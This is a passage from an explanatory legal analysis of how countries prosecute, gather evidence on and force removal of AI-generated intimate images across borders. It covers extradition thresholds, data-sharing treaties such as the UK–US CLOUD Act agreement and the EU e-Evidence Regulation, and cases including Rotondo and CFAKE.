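The UK–US extradition treaty of 2003 covers conduct that carries a maximum prison sentence of one year or more in both countries. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the post-Brexit treaty between the United Kingdom and the EU, governs surrender between the United Kingdom and Ireland. If the suspect has not yet stood trial, the offence must carry a maximum prison sentence of at least twelve months in the country that issues the warrant. The EU's 2002 decision on the European arrest warrant, which governs surrender between member states, sets the same minimum.

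The table applies these rules to some of the offences already described.

| Request | Offence | Maximum sentence | Long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England to Ireland | Making | 6 months in England | No, and Ireland has no such offence |
| England to Ireland | Basic sharing | 6 months in England | No |
| England to Ireland | Sharing with a harmful or sexual purpose | 24 months in England | Yes |
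| Ireland to England | Lesser sharing offence | 12 months in Ireland | Yes, exactly |
| England to the US | Sharing to cause distress | 24 months in both | Yes, if the American definition is met |
| US (Texas) to England | Making | 12 months in Texas, 6 in England | No |
| Netherlands to Ireland | Making | 12 months in the Netherlands | Yes, but Ireland has no such offence |

Ireland can imprison someone for up to seven years for sharing an intimate image, but it cannot surrender a suspect to England on the basic sharing charge, because the English maximum is six months short of the required year. The planned increase to 51 weeks would still leave it about a week short.

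English prosecutors can avoid this problem by charging the two-year offence, but they then have to prove that the creator's purpose was to distress the woman or to gratify someone. Offenders often say they posted the image as a joke, and a creator who did may have had neither purpose. If a jury might believe that, extradition rests on a charge that could fail at trial.

The rules differ for people who flee after their trial. Under the UK–EU agreement, a country can request the extradition of someone who has already received a prison sentence of at least four months. If an English court sentences a man to five months for basic sharing and he then flees to Dublin, he can be extradited, although he could not have been before the trial.

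Within the EU, the directive requires the maximum sentence for sharing to be at least one year, which is just long enough for a European arrest warrant. Member states also waive the dual criminality check for 32 categories of serious offence if the maximum sentence is at least three years. The categories include child sexual exploitation and computer-related crime, but none specifically covers intimate images of adults.

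### Nationality, place and trial at home

Many countries traditionally refuse to extradite their own citizens. The UK–US treaty does not allow refusal based on nationality. EU countries also cannot refuse on that basis to surrender a citizen to each other for trial, though they can insist that the citizen return home to serve any sentence. The UK–EU agreement let countries opt out of surrendering their nationals. France and Germany did so, but Ireland did not, so Irish citizenship would not by itself protect the Dublin creator.

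The place of the offence could be a bigger obstacle. Irish law bars surrender for an offence committed outside the requesting country if Ireland could not prosecute the same act committed outside Ireland. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in 2012 when it refused to surrender Ian Bailey, a British man, to France over the killing of a French woman in County Cork, which he denied. France claimed jurisdiction because the victim was French, but Irish law did not let Ireland try a foreigner for killing an Irish person abroad. A French court convicted Bailey in his absence in 2019, but he remained in Ireland until he died in 2024. To avoid this, an English warrant for the Dublin creator would need to describe sharing that took place at least partly in England.

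English judges can also refuse to extradite a suspect if much of the alleged activity took place in the United Kingdom and a trial elsewhere would not be in the interests of justice. In 2018 the High Court relied partly on this power to stop the extradition of Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government computers from his home in Suffolk. The alleged victims were American, but the court thought Love should face any trial in England because so much of the activity had happened there. A creator who works in Britain could make a similar argument.

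If extradition fails or would take too long, the country where the suspect lives can try them there. In the Manchester case, this looks like the better option from the start. The creator uploaded the image in Ireland, so an Irish court has jurisdiction without a special rule, and no treaty minimum applies. The more serious Irish offence carries a much longer maximum sentence than any English offence, and the lesser one requires no proof of purpose.

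The disadvantage is that the woman in Manchester would depend on police and prosecutors in another country, who may have more urgent work. She might also have to give evidence there.

### Prosecutions so far

The first person sentenced under the TAKE IT DOWN Act was James Strahler, an American prosecuted in his home state of Ohio. Federal prosecutors charged him with cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted*. He pleaded guilty. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a court sentenced him to fifteen years in September 2026, after a search of his devices turned up over 3,000 abuse images, some real and others made with AI. Most of those years are probably for his other crimes, because publishing a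 forgery of an adult carries only two.

By July 2026 the Justice Department had won at least three cases involving nudified or otherwise manipulated images, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarises a count by the news site Court Watch. Each offender had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against a former boyfriend or colleague who makes a single image. If prosecutors struggle with such cases at home, they are unlikely to spend months trying to extradite someone for the same offence.

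In the clearest international case so far, the United States seized a website's domains and France arrested a suspect. *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, describes the operation against CFAKE.com and a sister domain, which carried hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, including heads of state and journalists. The operation began when Italian police told American investigators about the site. The Americans gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. In June 2026 a federal judge issued a warrant to seize the domains, the first such seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. After their own investigation, the French authorities arrested the suspect in Nice on French charges and seized cryptocurrency.

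This arrangement avoided most of the obstacles to extradition. Nobody had to compare maximum sentences or ask France to surrender a suspect, and each country used its enforcement powers only on its own territory. It also left open how far the American statute extends, because the suspect is not facing an American court and the judge found only probable cause to believe people were using the domains to break the Act, a much lower standard than proof at trial. The method depends on the suspect's country having a suitable offence and being willing to use it.

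France and the United States worked together in the same way in October 2026 against NudeLeaksTeens, which sold hacked private pictures and images of child abuse. American authorities seized two domains while French police arrested a 25-year-old man suspected of being the main administrator, according to Newsroom America's *US and French Authorities Seize NudeLeaksTeens Domains, Arrest Suspect in Northern France* (2026). The images were real and some were of children, so the case illustrates the method but is little guide to the law on synthetic images of adults.

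State prosecutors have also begun to act. In September 2026, the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of twelve websites with synthetic images of about 1,200 people, most of them celebrities. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) quotes him as saying that his office could act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan", which would cover nearly every public website in the world. His office was investigating the people who ran and used the sites, but the announcement concerned the seizures. A claim this broad is easier to make when seizing a website than when prosecuting a defendant whose lawyer can challenge it.

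### Anthony Rotondo's trip to the Gold Coast

The Australian case against Anthony Rotondo was civil, but it illustrates how much depends on where the offender is. Between November 2022 and May 2023, while living in the Philippines, he posted twelve deepfakes of six Australian public figures on MrDeepFakes. Section 75 of Australia's Online Safety Act prohibits posting an intimate image without consent if either the poster or the person shown ordinarily lives in Australia, so it applied to him wherever he was (*eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)*, Federal Court of Australia, 2025).

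On 5 May 2023 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, emailed him a notice to remove two images and a direction to delete his copies. He replied that evening that he was not a resident of Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me". He invited the regulator to get an arrest warrant. That month he posted six more images, some of them in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. The regulator sent two fines of A$3,300, which he did not pay.

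Rotondo then flew to Brisbane, arriving on 10 October, at least partly to watch a car race on the Gold Coast, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 2)* (2023). The federal police told the regulator that he had arrived, and it sued him nine days later. A judge ordered him to take the images down and keep the court papers confidential. He responded by emailing the papers, with more deepfakes attached, to the regulator and 49 other addresses, some of them at news organisations.

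On 27 October another judge issued a warrant for his arrest for contempt of court, finding that he would otherwise probably go back to the Philippines. Queensland police arrested him that day, but on unrelated state charges. About a week later, in custody, he gave the regulator his login details so that its staff could remove the images. The images came down within about a month of his arrival, after five months of emails had achieved nothing.

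In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023), Rotondo admitted contempt and the Federal Court of Australia fined him a total of A$25,000. In September 2025 the court added A$343,500 in civil penalties, plus costs. It set the penalties at A$15,000 to A$18,500 for each image he had posted before the notice and A$35,000 for each one he posted after it. The judge accepted that the images would probably never have come down without Rotondo's cooperation.

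If he had stayed in the Philippines, the regulator could not have used extradition, which is for criminal charges. It could have sued him and perhaps won a judgment in his absence, but it would have had no obvious way to make him pay or hand over his password. The outcome owed a good deal to luck, because he flew to the regulator's country for a car race after telling it to get a warrant, and few offenders would do that.

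### Should the victim's country always have jurisdiction?

Australia's section 75 treats the victim's home as a sufficient reason to act. Some campaigners and lawyers would like criminal law everywhere to do the same. The argument can be set out like this:

1. The harm happens where the victim lives, because that is where her family, friends and employer see the image.
2. A state has a duty to protect the people who live there, including from threats that come from abroad.
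3. The offender's country may have no suitable offence, or may not care much about a foreign victim.
4. Anyone who posts a sexual image of a real person can expect it to affect her at home.
5. The victim's country should therefore always be able to prosecute.

The point about harm is convincing for most posted images, but not for one that stays on a laptop in Dublin and that the woman never hears about. The state's duty to protect its residents gives it a reason to act, though other states may have equally good reasons. The worry that the offender's country will not act is justified in some cases, since Ireland does not punish making the images, but the French arrest over CFAKE shows that some countries are willing to act.

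The fourth premise raises the problem of fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out which laws apply to them. A man who posts a nude of his former partner usually knows where she lives and can hardly complain if her country's law applies, but a stranger who takes a woman's photograph from social media may not know what country she is in. In *Regina v Perrin*, the court upheld the conviction despite the defence's related objection that if every country where people can read a page may apply its own law, the strictest law ends up governing everyone.

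That objection is stronger against Bragg's test of accessibility than against a rule based on the victim's home, which usually identifies one country. Lawmakers can weaken the objection further by requiring that the act also be a crime where the offender did it, as section 72 does for anyone who was not a British national at the time. Authorities can also tell the offender what the law prohibits. Rotondo could not plausibly claim ignorance of Australian law after 5 May, and the court penalised his later posts at roughly twice the earlier rate.

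When several countries have jurisdiction, more than one might also try the same person. EU law generally prevents a second trial for the same acts after a final judgment in another member state. The UK–US extradition treaty bars extradition if the requested country has already convicted or acquitted the suspect of the offence. But no general rule of international law prevents two countries from trying the same person, and the US constitutional ban on double jeopardy does not stop a prosecution after a foreign one.

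Governments have so far treated the victim's nationality or home as an optional ground for jurisdiction. The UN convention on cybercrime allows a country to claim jurisdiction over offences committed against its nationals anywhere, as Fathima notes in *Across Nations, Across Identities*, and the EU directive leaves the choice to member states. A rule that "always" gave the victim's country jurisdiction would be too broad, because it would cover images that were never shared and offenders who could not have known whose law applied. There is a good case for a narrower rule that covers only images the offender shared, requires either that the act was a crime where it took place or that the offender knew where the victim lived, and bars a second trial. This rule would probably cover the Manchester creator, but England would still need Ireland's help to make the arrest.

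## Getting evidence held in another country

English police have to identify the Dublin creator before England can put them on trial. The police can see the image, but companies in the United States, Ireland and Hong Kong hold the records behind it. Many investigations have this problem. The European Commission estimated that electronic evidence matters in 85% of criminal investigations, and that in 65% of those the police need some of it from another EU country, according to EUbusiness' *EU cross-border crime investigations to speed up* (2023).

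| Evidence | What it can show | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | A name, email address or phone number, possibly false | While the account is open, and often for a short time afterwards |
| Login addresses | Which internet connection the poster used, and when | Each platform decides; some delete them within weeks or months |
| Payment records | Who paid for the tool or the image | Often five years or more, because of money-laundering rules |
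| Messages | Who received the image, and why the poster sent it | Until the user deletes them; the company may be unable to read encrypted ones |
| The image file | The picture itself, and sometimes when and how someone made it | Until the user or the host deletes it |

These periods are approximate. The United States has no general law requiring platforms to keep records about their users, so practice varies by company. In January 2026 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, asked governments what an international instrument on deepfakes should contain. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that Slovakia wanted the instrument to set retention periods for computer data.

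The IP address recorded at a login rarely identifies anyone by itself, because only the internet provider that assigned it knows which customer was using it at the time. Investigators therefore usually need records from both the online service and the internet provider, and the provider may delete its records while they wait for the service to answer. In Britain, ministers can order internet providers to keep such records for up to twelve months.

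Police can reduce this risk by asking a company to preserve data, which means keeping a copy that the police cannot yet see. In the Manchester case, they should make this request before the woman asks the platform to take the picture down, since the platform may delete the evidence along with the picture.

### A request to the United States, step by step

The traditional way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance, in which one government formally asks another to obtain it. The United Kingdom and the United States have had a treaty on this since the 1990s. A request for records from an American platform goes roughly like this:

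1. The police tell a prosecutor which account they are interested in, what data they want and how it relates to the offence.
2. The prosecutor writes a letter of request. It goes to the Office of International Affairs at the US Department of Justice, normally through the Home Office.
3. American lawyers check that the request meets the requirements of US law. If it has too little detail, they send it back with questions.
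4. A US government lawyer obtains a subpoena for basic account details, or asks a federal judge for a warrant to get the content of messages. For a warrant, the judge needs probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime.
5. The company finds the data and hands it over.
6. The Justice Department sends it to Britain, where prosecutors can normally use it only for the case they described.

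Treaties tend to list similar reasons for which a government can refuse a request for evidence. Article 40 of the UN convention on cybercrime, in the text from the Council of the European Union, lets a government refuse if the conduct is not a crime in its own country, if the matter is trivial, or if helping would harm its security or other essential interests. The government also need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe the request's real purpose is to punish someone for their sex, race, religion or political opinions. It must give reasons for any refusal.

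American officials may consider a case about a single image too minor. US law also applies a dual criminality test to search warrants in foreign cases, which requires that the conduct would carry more than a year in prison under federal or state law if it had happened in the United States. Publishing a digital forgery meets that test because the federal maximum is two years. An English request about an image that nobody shared would have to rely on a state law such as Florida's.

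A review group appointed by President Obama reported in December 2013 that foreign requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average, and the European Commission gave the same average for mutual legal assistance in 2018. Both figures are old, and neither is specific to intimate images. If they are still roughly right, an English police force investigating the basic sharing offence will often struggle to get evidence from abroad in time, because prosecutors normally have only six months to bring that charge.

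UN News' *When justice fails*, an account of UN Women's work on deepfake abuse, reports that platforms are often slow or unwilling to share data with police in cross-border cases, and that backlogs in digital forensics stall some investigations.

### Asking the company directly

US law generally forbids American companies to give foreign police the content of their users' messages, so foreign police usually need an American warrant to get it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the US government lift this ban for countries it has an agreement with. The United Kingdom signed the first agreement in 2019, and it came into force in October 2022.

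British police send their requests to the Investigatory Powers Unit at the Home Office, according to The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies*. The unit checks a request and sends it straight to the company, so no American judge has to approve it. A company that thinks the agreement does not apply can raise an objection with the unit and then with the US Justice Department, which can block the request.

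The agreement has very different rules for different kinds of data. Its text, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, allows orders for messages, stored files and traffic data (records of who communicated with whom, and when) only in cases of "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country making the request. There is no dual criminality test, so the conduct need not be a crime in the other country. But the English offences of making, requesting, sharing and threatening to share synthetic intimate images do not qualify, because none carries more than two years.

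Requests for subscriber information are much easier. Article 10 allows them for any crime, and the definition includes the user's name and address, "assigned network address", device identifiers, session times and means of payment. This should cover most of what police need to identify the person behind an anonymous account. For some of these records, British law generally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least twelve months, but it makes an exception for offences that necessarily involve sending a communication or invading someone's privacy, which sharing an intimate image presumably does.

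British orders for content under the agreement cannot target an American citizen or permanent resident, or anyone in the United States. These limits do not apply to requests for subscriber information alone, so police in Manchester could find out that an account belongs to a man in Ohio but could not use the agreement to read his messages. If the target is in a third country and is not British, the Home Office normally has to tell the authorities there.

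Article 10 also allows either country to ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, and to extend this once by another 90. The total of 180 days is long enough for many requests under the agreement, but mutual legal assistance has tended to take ten months. A formal request may therefore need to reach the American authorities well before the second period ends.

Australia's agreement with the United States came into force in January 2024 and has the same three-year threshold. Australia's federal offence of transmitting an intimate image carries up to six years in prison, so Australian police can order an American company to produce messages in cases where English police cannot. The company may still have no readable messages to produce.

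### The European routes

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state send an order to a service provider in another without asking that country's government first. It covers providers that offer services in the EU, even if their headquarters are elsewhere, and requires them to name an office or representative to receive the orders. Denmark does not take part, but Ireland does, and many American platforms run their European business from Dublin.

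According to eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published*, authorities can order subscriber data, or other data requested only to identify a user, for any criminal offence. For other traffic data and for content, the offence must carry a maximum prison sentence of at least three years in the country issuing the order, or be on a separate list. The list includes child sexual abuse, terrorism, payment fraud and attacks on computer systems, but not intimate images of adults. A prosecutor can approve an order made only to identify a user, but a judge must approve an order for content.

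Providers generally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency, according to *EU e-Evidence*, a guide by Prighter, which sells compliance services. They may also have to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by another 30.

Before the Regulation, police often asked foreign companies for data informally, and American companies could choose to hand over account details but not content. Sachoulidou (2024), in *Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters*, argues that the EU has now made this practice official and thereby shifted law enforcement tasks onto private firms. A platform's legal department may be the first outside body to examine an order, and it has little reason to spend money defending a user.

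The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty in force since 2004, is the main international agreement on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026. They include the United Kingdom, the United States and France, which used it to share evidence in the CFAKE case. Ireland signed in 2002 but has never ratified it, and South Korea has been invited to join. The convention doesn't require an offence to carry a minimum sentence before countries can share electronic evidence about it. A country can ask another to preserve data quickly while it prepares a full request, but getting the data itself still usually requires mutual legal assistance.

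A Second Protocol would let police ask foreign companies directly for subscriber information. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to take effect. By June 2026, only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it. Another 48 countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States and France, had signed but not ratified it.

### The UN convention and synthetic images

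The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach countries that have stayed outside the Budapest system, including China. According to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, ninety-six countries have signed it, though not the United States, and only three have ratified it, out of the forty needed to bring it into force. The three are Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. Qatar declared that it is not bound by Article 16, on intimate images, because the article conflicts with Islamic law and national values, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's register of the treaty's parties, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*.

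Whether Article 16 covers synthetic images also affects whether countries must help each other collect evidence about them. The treaty requires this help for any offence it creates, whatever the sentence, but for other offences only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. England could therefore use the treaty to request evidence about the sharing of a synthetic image if Article 16 covers such images, but not otherwise, because even the more serious English offence has a maximum sentence of two years.

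The doubt comes from the treaty's wording about private recordings. In *When It's Not You, But Your Face*, Sharma reads this wording as excluding fabricated pictures. The person shown must also still have had a reasonable expectation of privacy at the time of the offence. Sharma adds that the treaty's forgery article is no substitute, since it covers only false data meant to be treated as genuine "for legal purposes".

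The Dutch government disagrees. In its answer to the Council of Europe's questionnaire, quoted by Peralta Gutiérrez, it argued that the conduct is already a crime under the convention and that the use of a particular technology does not exclude deepfakes. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, make a similar point about AI in general. This is a good answer to the view that the treaty covers only camera images, but not really to Sharma's objection that the picture records nothing private, however someone made it.

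The chair of the negotiations explained in the United Nations' *Interpretative notes on specific articles of the updated draft text* (2024) that Article 16 leaves countries free to take other measures on related matters. A country can therefore punish people who share synthetic images, but it is unclear whether its new offence would count as one of the treaty's own and so qualify for help regardless of the sentence it carries. The article's wording fits an altered copy of a private photograph fairly well, but it fits a nude made from a graduation portrait badly, which would give an unwilling government a reasonable argument for refusing to help.

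Of the sixteen governments that answered the questionnaire, only one thought that existing international instruments dealt with deepfakes to a large extent. Twelve wanted a new instrument, though most of those who chose a form preferred a non-binding recommendation. The United Kingdom and Germany opposed any new instrument. Anjum and Abdalla report that Brazil has raised technology-facilitated violence against women and children in discussions about a protocol to the UN treaty.

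### Which offences are serious enough

The table sets out the minimum sentence for each route, measured by the maximum a court could impose, not the sentence the offender is likely to get.

| Route | In use? | To identify a user | For traffic data or content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance, UK to US | Yes | No fixed minimum | For a search warrant, more than 1 year under US federal or state law |
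| UK–US agreement | Since October 2022 | Any crime | 3 years |
| Australia–US agreement | Since January 2024 | Depends partly on Australian law | 3 years |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Since August 2026 | Any offence | 3 years, or a listed offence |
| Budapest Convention | Since 2004 | No minimum in the treaty | No minimum in the treaty |
| Second Protocol to Budapest | Not by June 2026 | Any offence | Traffic data for any offence; content through ordinary assistance |
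| UN convention | No | None for the treaty's own offences; 4 years for others | The same |

The next table compares some of the offences with the two thresholds. Meeting a threshold helps only if the country belongs to the arrangement that sets it, so Canada's ten-year maximum sentence does not give its police access to the UK–US agreement.

| Offence involving an adult | Maximum | At least 3 years? | At least 4 years? |
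|---|---|---|---|
| England: making, requesting or basic sharing | 6 months | No | No |
| England: sharing with a harmful or sexual purpose | 2 years | No | No |
| United States: publishing a digital forgery | 2 years | No | No |
| Netherlands: distributing | 2 years | No | No |
| Ireland: lesser sharing offence | 12 months | No | No |
| France: publishing online | 3 years | Yes, exactly | No |
| Florida: making | 5 years | Yes | Yes |
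| Australia (federal): transmitting | 6 years | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland: sharing with intent or recklessness | 7 years | Yes | Yes |
| Canada: distributing | 10 years | Yes | Yes |

The three-year threshold excludes all the English offences in the table and the main American one, but several other countries have maximum sentences high enough to meet it. Identifying a user is easier under both the UK–US agreement and the e-Evidence Regulation.

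The fast route gives English prosecutors the creator's name but not the content of messages. This limit matters most when they have to prove a motive. Extraditing the creator from Ireland would depend on that proof, and the best evidence might be a message to a friend explaining why the creator posted the picture.

Irish police may find the evidence elsewhere. The friend could hand over a copy, or police could find one on the creator's phone. Police can also get an order for content if they are genuinely investigating a more serious crime, such as blackmail if the creator demanded money.

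### Police in Manchester

Greater Manchester Police would probably start by saving a copy of the post and asking the American platform to preserve the account. They could then ask for subscriber information through the Home Office, under the UK–US agreement. Suppose the platform sends back a false name, an email address and an IP address used to log in, which belongs to an Irish internet provider.

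The agreement with the United States does not cover an Irish company, and Ireland is not a party to the Budapest Convention. The police would need mutual legal assistance from Ireland under a 1959 European treaty and the UK–EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which normally gives the Irish authorities 45 days to decide on a request and another 90 to carry it out. The provider may still have a record of the customer. The Irish police could then search the creator's home for the laptop if an Irish court allowed it.

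If the British police also want the creator's messages from the American platform, they have to go through the six stages of an ordinary request. The image should meet the American definition of a digital forgery, because it is a realistic nude.

The Hong Kong company could confirm that someone used its tool to make the image, and perhaps who paid. Hong Kong suspended its mutual legal assistance agreement with the United Kingdom in 2020 after a dispute over Hong Kong's national security law. British police can still ask for the evidence, but no treaty obliges Hong Kong to respond. China has signed but not ratified the UN convention, which might one day provide another route.

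The unknown user who copied the picture to a forum is harder to trace. If the forum uses an American content delivery network, the police could ask that firm who pays for the account. This might lead them to the forum's operator, who might have records of the user who posted the copy. Each step depends on someone having given their real details.

### If the woman lived in France

If the woman lived in Lyon instead and everything else were the same, French prosecutors would not have to argue about where the creator acted, because French law treats an online offence against someone who lives in France as committed in France. The maximum sentence for publishing a synthetic sexual image online is three years, which is just long enough to allow an order for content.

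The French authorities could first send an order to the platform's Dublin office for the creator's account details and the IP address used to log in. They could then send another to the Irish internet provider for the name of the customer using that address. Each company would normally have ten days to respond, so they could have a name within a month, while a British force might still be waiting for Ireland to decide on its request.

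A French judge would have to approve the order for the creator's messages. Because the creator lives in Ireland, the French authorities would also have to notify their Irish counterparts, who could object on limited grounds, such as a serious breach of fundamental rights or the absence of an equivalent Irish crime. Ireland punishes sharing these images, so the second objection should fail. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, authorities can issue an order only under the same conditions as in a similar domestic case.

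The platform might still object that American law forbids it to hand over the messages. The EU and the United States have been negotiating an agreement like the British one since 2019. Without an agreement, a French court would have to weigh the conflict between the two laws, and the ten-day deadline would have little effect. Requests for identifying data do not usually raise this conflict.

France would have no special advantage in getting evidence from the Hong Kong company. The company may have to appoint a representative in the EU if it offers certain services there, but a firm that sells nudification tools to anonymous customers is unlikely to appoint one. French police would also need Irish help to search the creator's home.

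### Should countries raise sentences to get the data?

The simplest way to give English police faster access to messages would be to raise the maximum sentence for sharing an intimate image with a harmful purpose from two years to three. Judges would not have to pass longer sentences. Supporters can point out that the maximum is already at least three years in France, Australia and Ireland, and can argue that Parliament gave little thought to cross-border evidence when it set the English maximum.

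A country could meet a treaty's threshold for sharing evidence by raising the maximum sentence for an offence. The objection is that a maximum sentence should reflect how bad the conduct is. Courts use it as a guide to seriousness, so raising it for administrative reasons could still lead to longer prison terms. It would also give police more power to read private messages. Negotiators chose a high threshold partly to keep that power for serious cases, and raising the maximum does not make the conduct more serious.

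These objections apply much more strongly to the making offence. Raising its maximum from six months to three years would put someone who made an image and showed it to nobody in the same sentencing range as someone who published one to humiliate a former partner. The police would gain little, because they usually find such images on the maker's own device. A three-year maximum is easier to defend on the merits for harmful sharing.

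Governments could also keep maximum sentences as they are and add intimate-image offences to a list of offences that qualify whatever their maximum sentence, as the EU has done for child sexual abuse. Britain and the United States can amend their agreement at any time, and its first five-year term ends in October 2027, so they will soon have to discuss it anyway. The list would have to be specific, or each government would be tempted to add whatever offences it found convenient.

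### The human rights dispute over the UN convention

Russia first proposed the UN convention, and human rights groups worried from the start that governments would use it against critics. Some nevertheless welcome its article on intimate images. An interview in CIVICUS Lens' *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime* praises the new offence but criticises the treaty's safeguards as too weak. In *The final call*, Walker and Oliveira (2024) also count the intimate-image article among the treaty's good points, along with its clauses on human rights and non-discrimination.

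Most of the concern is about evidence. The four-year threshold depends on the sentence, not on what the person did, so a government that punishes online criticism with five years in prison could use the treaty to ask for a critic's messages. Article 24 requires safeguards such as independent review, but each country applies them under its own law. The chair's notes confirm that the treaty creates no international body to supervise them.

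Defenders reply that the treaty bars governments from reading it as permission to suppress human rights, and that a country can refuse a request it considers political. In a proposal on EU Monitor, the European Commission argues that the convention would give the EU and its members a basis for cooperating with many countries with which they have no agreement, while respecting EU law and values. The final text is also much narrower than what Russia wanted, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

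The right to refuse requests for evidence protects people whose data is held in a country willing to refuse. It does little for a dissident whose messages are held by a company in a country friendly to the government seeking those messages. The two governments could cooperate without the treaty, but the treaty would give their cooperation a standard procedure and some legitimacy.

The dispute may get worse before the treaty comes into force. Russia has proposed a protocol that would cover extremism and offences involving historical content, and China wants to criminalise spreading false information with AI, according to Anjum and Abdalla. The United Kingdom has asked for proof that the convention and other international agreements don't already cover a crime before it is added. Synthetic images of adults may well meet that test, but a protocol on them could also include the Russian and Chinese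 proposals. A clear statement by the parties that Article 16 covers synthetic images would help victims without opening the rest of the treaty to negotiation.

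## Which foreign platforms must remove images, and how fast

The police inquiry in Manchester could take months, and the woman in the picture may care more about getting it offline this week. She can contact the services that display it directly, without knowing who made it. Several countries now require those services to respond, even if their headquarters are abroad.

The table compares the main rules on images of adults.

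| Where | What ties a foreign service to the country | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreseeable injury in the US, or material conduct there | A valid request from the person shown or her representative | 48 hours | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| United Kingdom | Many UK users, a UK target market, or a material risk of significant harm to people there | Any alert to illegal content, or other awareness of it | "Swiftly"; ministers have announced a 48-hour rule | Ofcom recommends hash matching for some services |
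| European Union | An EU office, many users in a member state, or services aimed at one | A clear notice from anyone, or an official order | No fixed number of hours | Only if a court or authority orders it |
| Australia | The poster or the person shown ordinarily lives in Australia | A notice from the eSafety Commissioner | 24 hours, unless the regulator allows longer | No separate duty |
| India | A computer or network in India is involved | A complaint from the person shown or her representative | 2 hours | Large platforms must try to find copies of material they removed on official orders |

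### The American 48-hour rule

The U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act gave covered platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request the removal of intimate images of themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the law. Its guide for businesses lists social media, messaging, gaming, and image- and video-sharing services among the covered platforms. The law firm ZwillGen thinks hosting services and collaboration tools could also qualify, depending on how the FTC reads the statute.

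Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists four parts of a valid request: the signature of the woman depicted, enough information for the platform to find the image, a brief statement of her good-faith belief that it is non-consensual, and contact details. Someone she authorises can sign and submit the request for her.

A person requesting removal has to show much less than a prosecutor would. The removal rules do not require harm or intent to cause it, and they have no exception for matters of public concern. They also refer to intimate visual depictions in general, without repeating the requirement that a forgery be indistinguishable from a real picture. The FTC's guide confirms that digital forgeries count, but neither it nor the statute settles whether a platform must remove an obvious fake.

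The platform has 48 hours from receiving a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC tells companies that victims do not have to report each duplicate. Orrick says the extent of this duty is still uncertain. "Known" might mean only copies the platform has already noticed, or every copy of an image it now knows about. The second reading would help victims much more, and the FTC seems to adopt it in its guide. Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, doubts whether the duty to look for duplicates is constitutional.

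A platform that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. About a week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson reminded fifteen companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit, of their duties (FTC, 2026). The agency also opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that fail to act. The Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform that fails to remove an image on time.

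### Requests from outside the United States

Nothing in the Act prevents the woman in Manchester from using the American process. Congress gave the right to use it to any "identifiable individual" who appears in the image, and the definition of that term does not mention citizenship or residence. The FTC's guide adds that people do not need an account on the platform, but it does not address where they live.

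American statutes normally apply only within the United States, but this would be a weak defence for an American company, because the duty governs its conduct at home and the statute protects the person in the image wherever she is. No court seems to have decided the point. A British victim might also struggle to find the right form. When Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked Instagram's app in May 2026, a small note at the bottom of the reporting screen offered a more detailed report to people "in the US".

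If the platform ignores her, she can complain to the FTC. Its power over a foreign company is less certain. Congress gave the agency the same jurisdiction over removals as it has under the Federal Trade Commission Act. Since 2006 that Act has covered unfair practices in foreign commerce if they cause or are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States, or involve material conduct there. The likely results are:

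| Service | Victim | Basis for FTC action |
|---|---|---|
| American platform | In Manchester | Material conduct in the United States |
| Foreign forum with American visitors | In Ohio | Foreseeable injury in the United States |
| Foreign forum on rented American servers | In Manchester | Arguably, material conduct in the United States |
| Foreign forum with no American users, servers or suppliers | In Manchester | Probably none |

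The woman has a good claim against the American social platform, but perhaps none against the forum where an unknown user posted the copy. If the forum uses an American content delivery network, the FTC could argue that part of the conduct takes place in the United States. The FTC would still have to find the forum's operator and persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over them.

### The United Kingdom's links test

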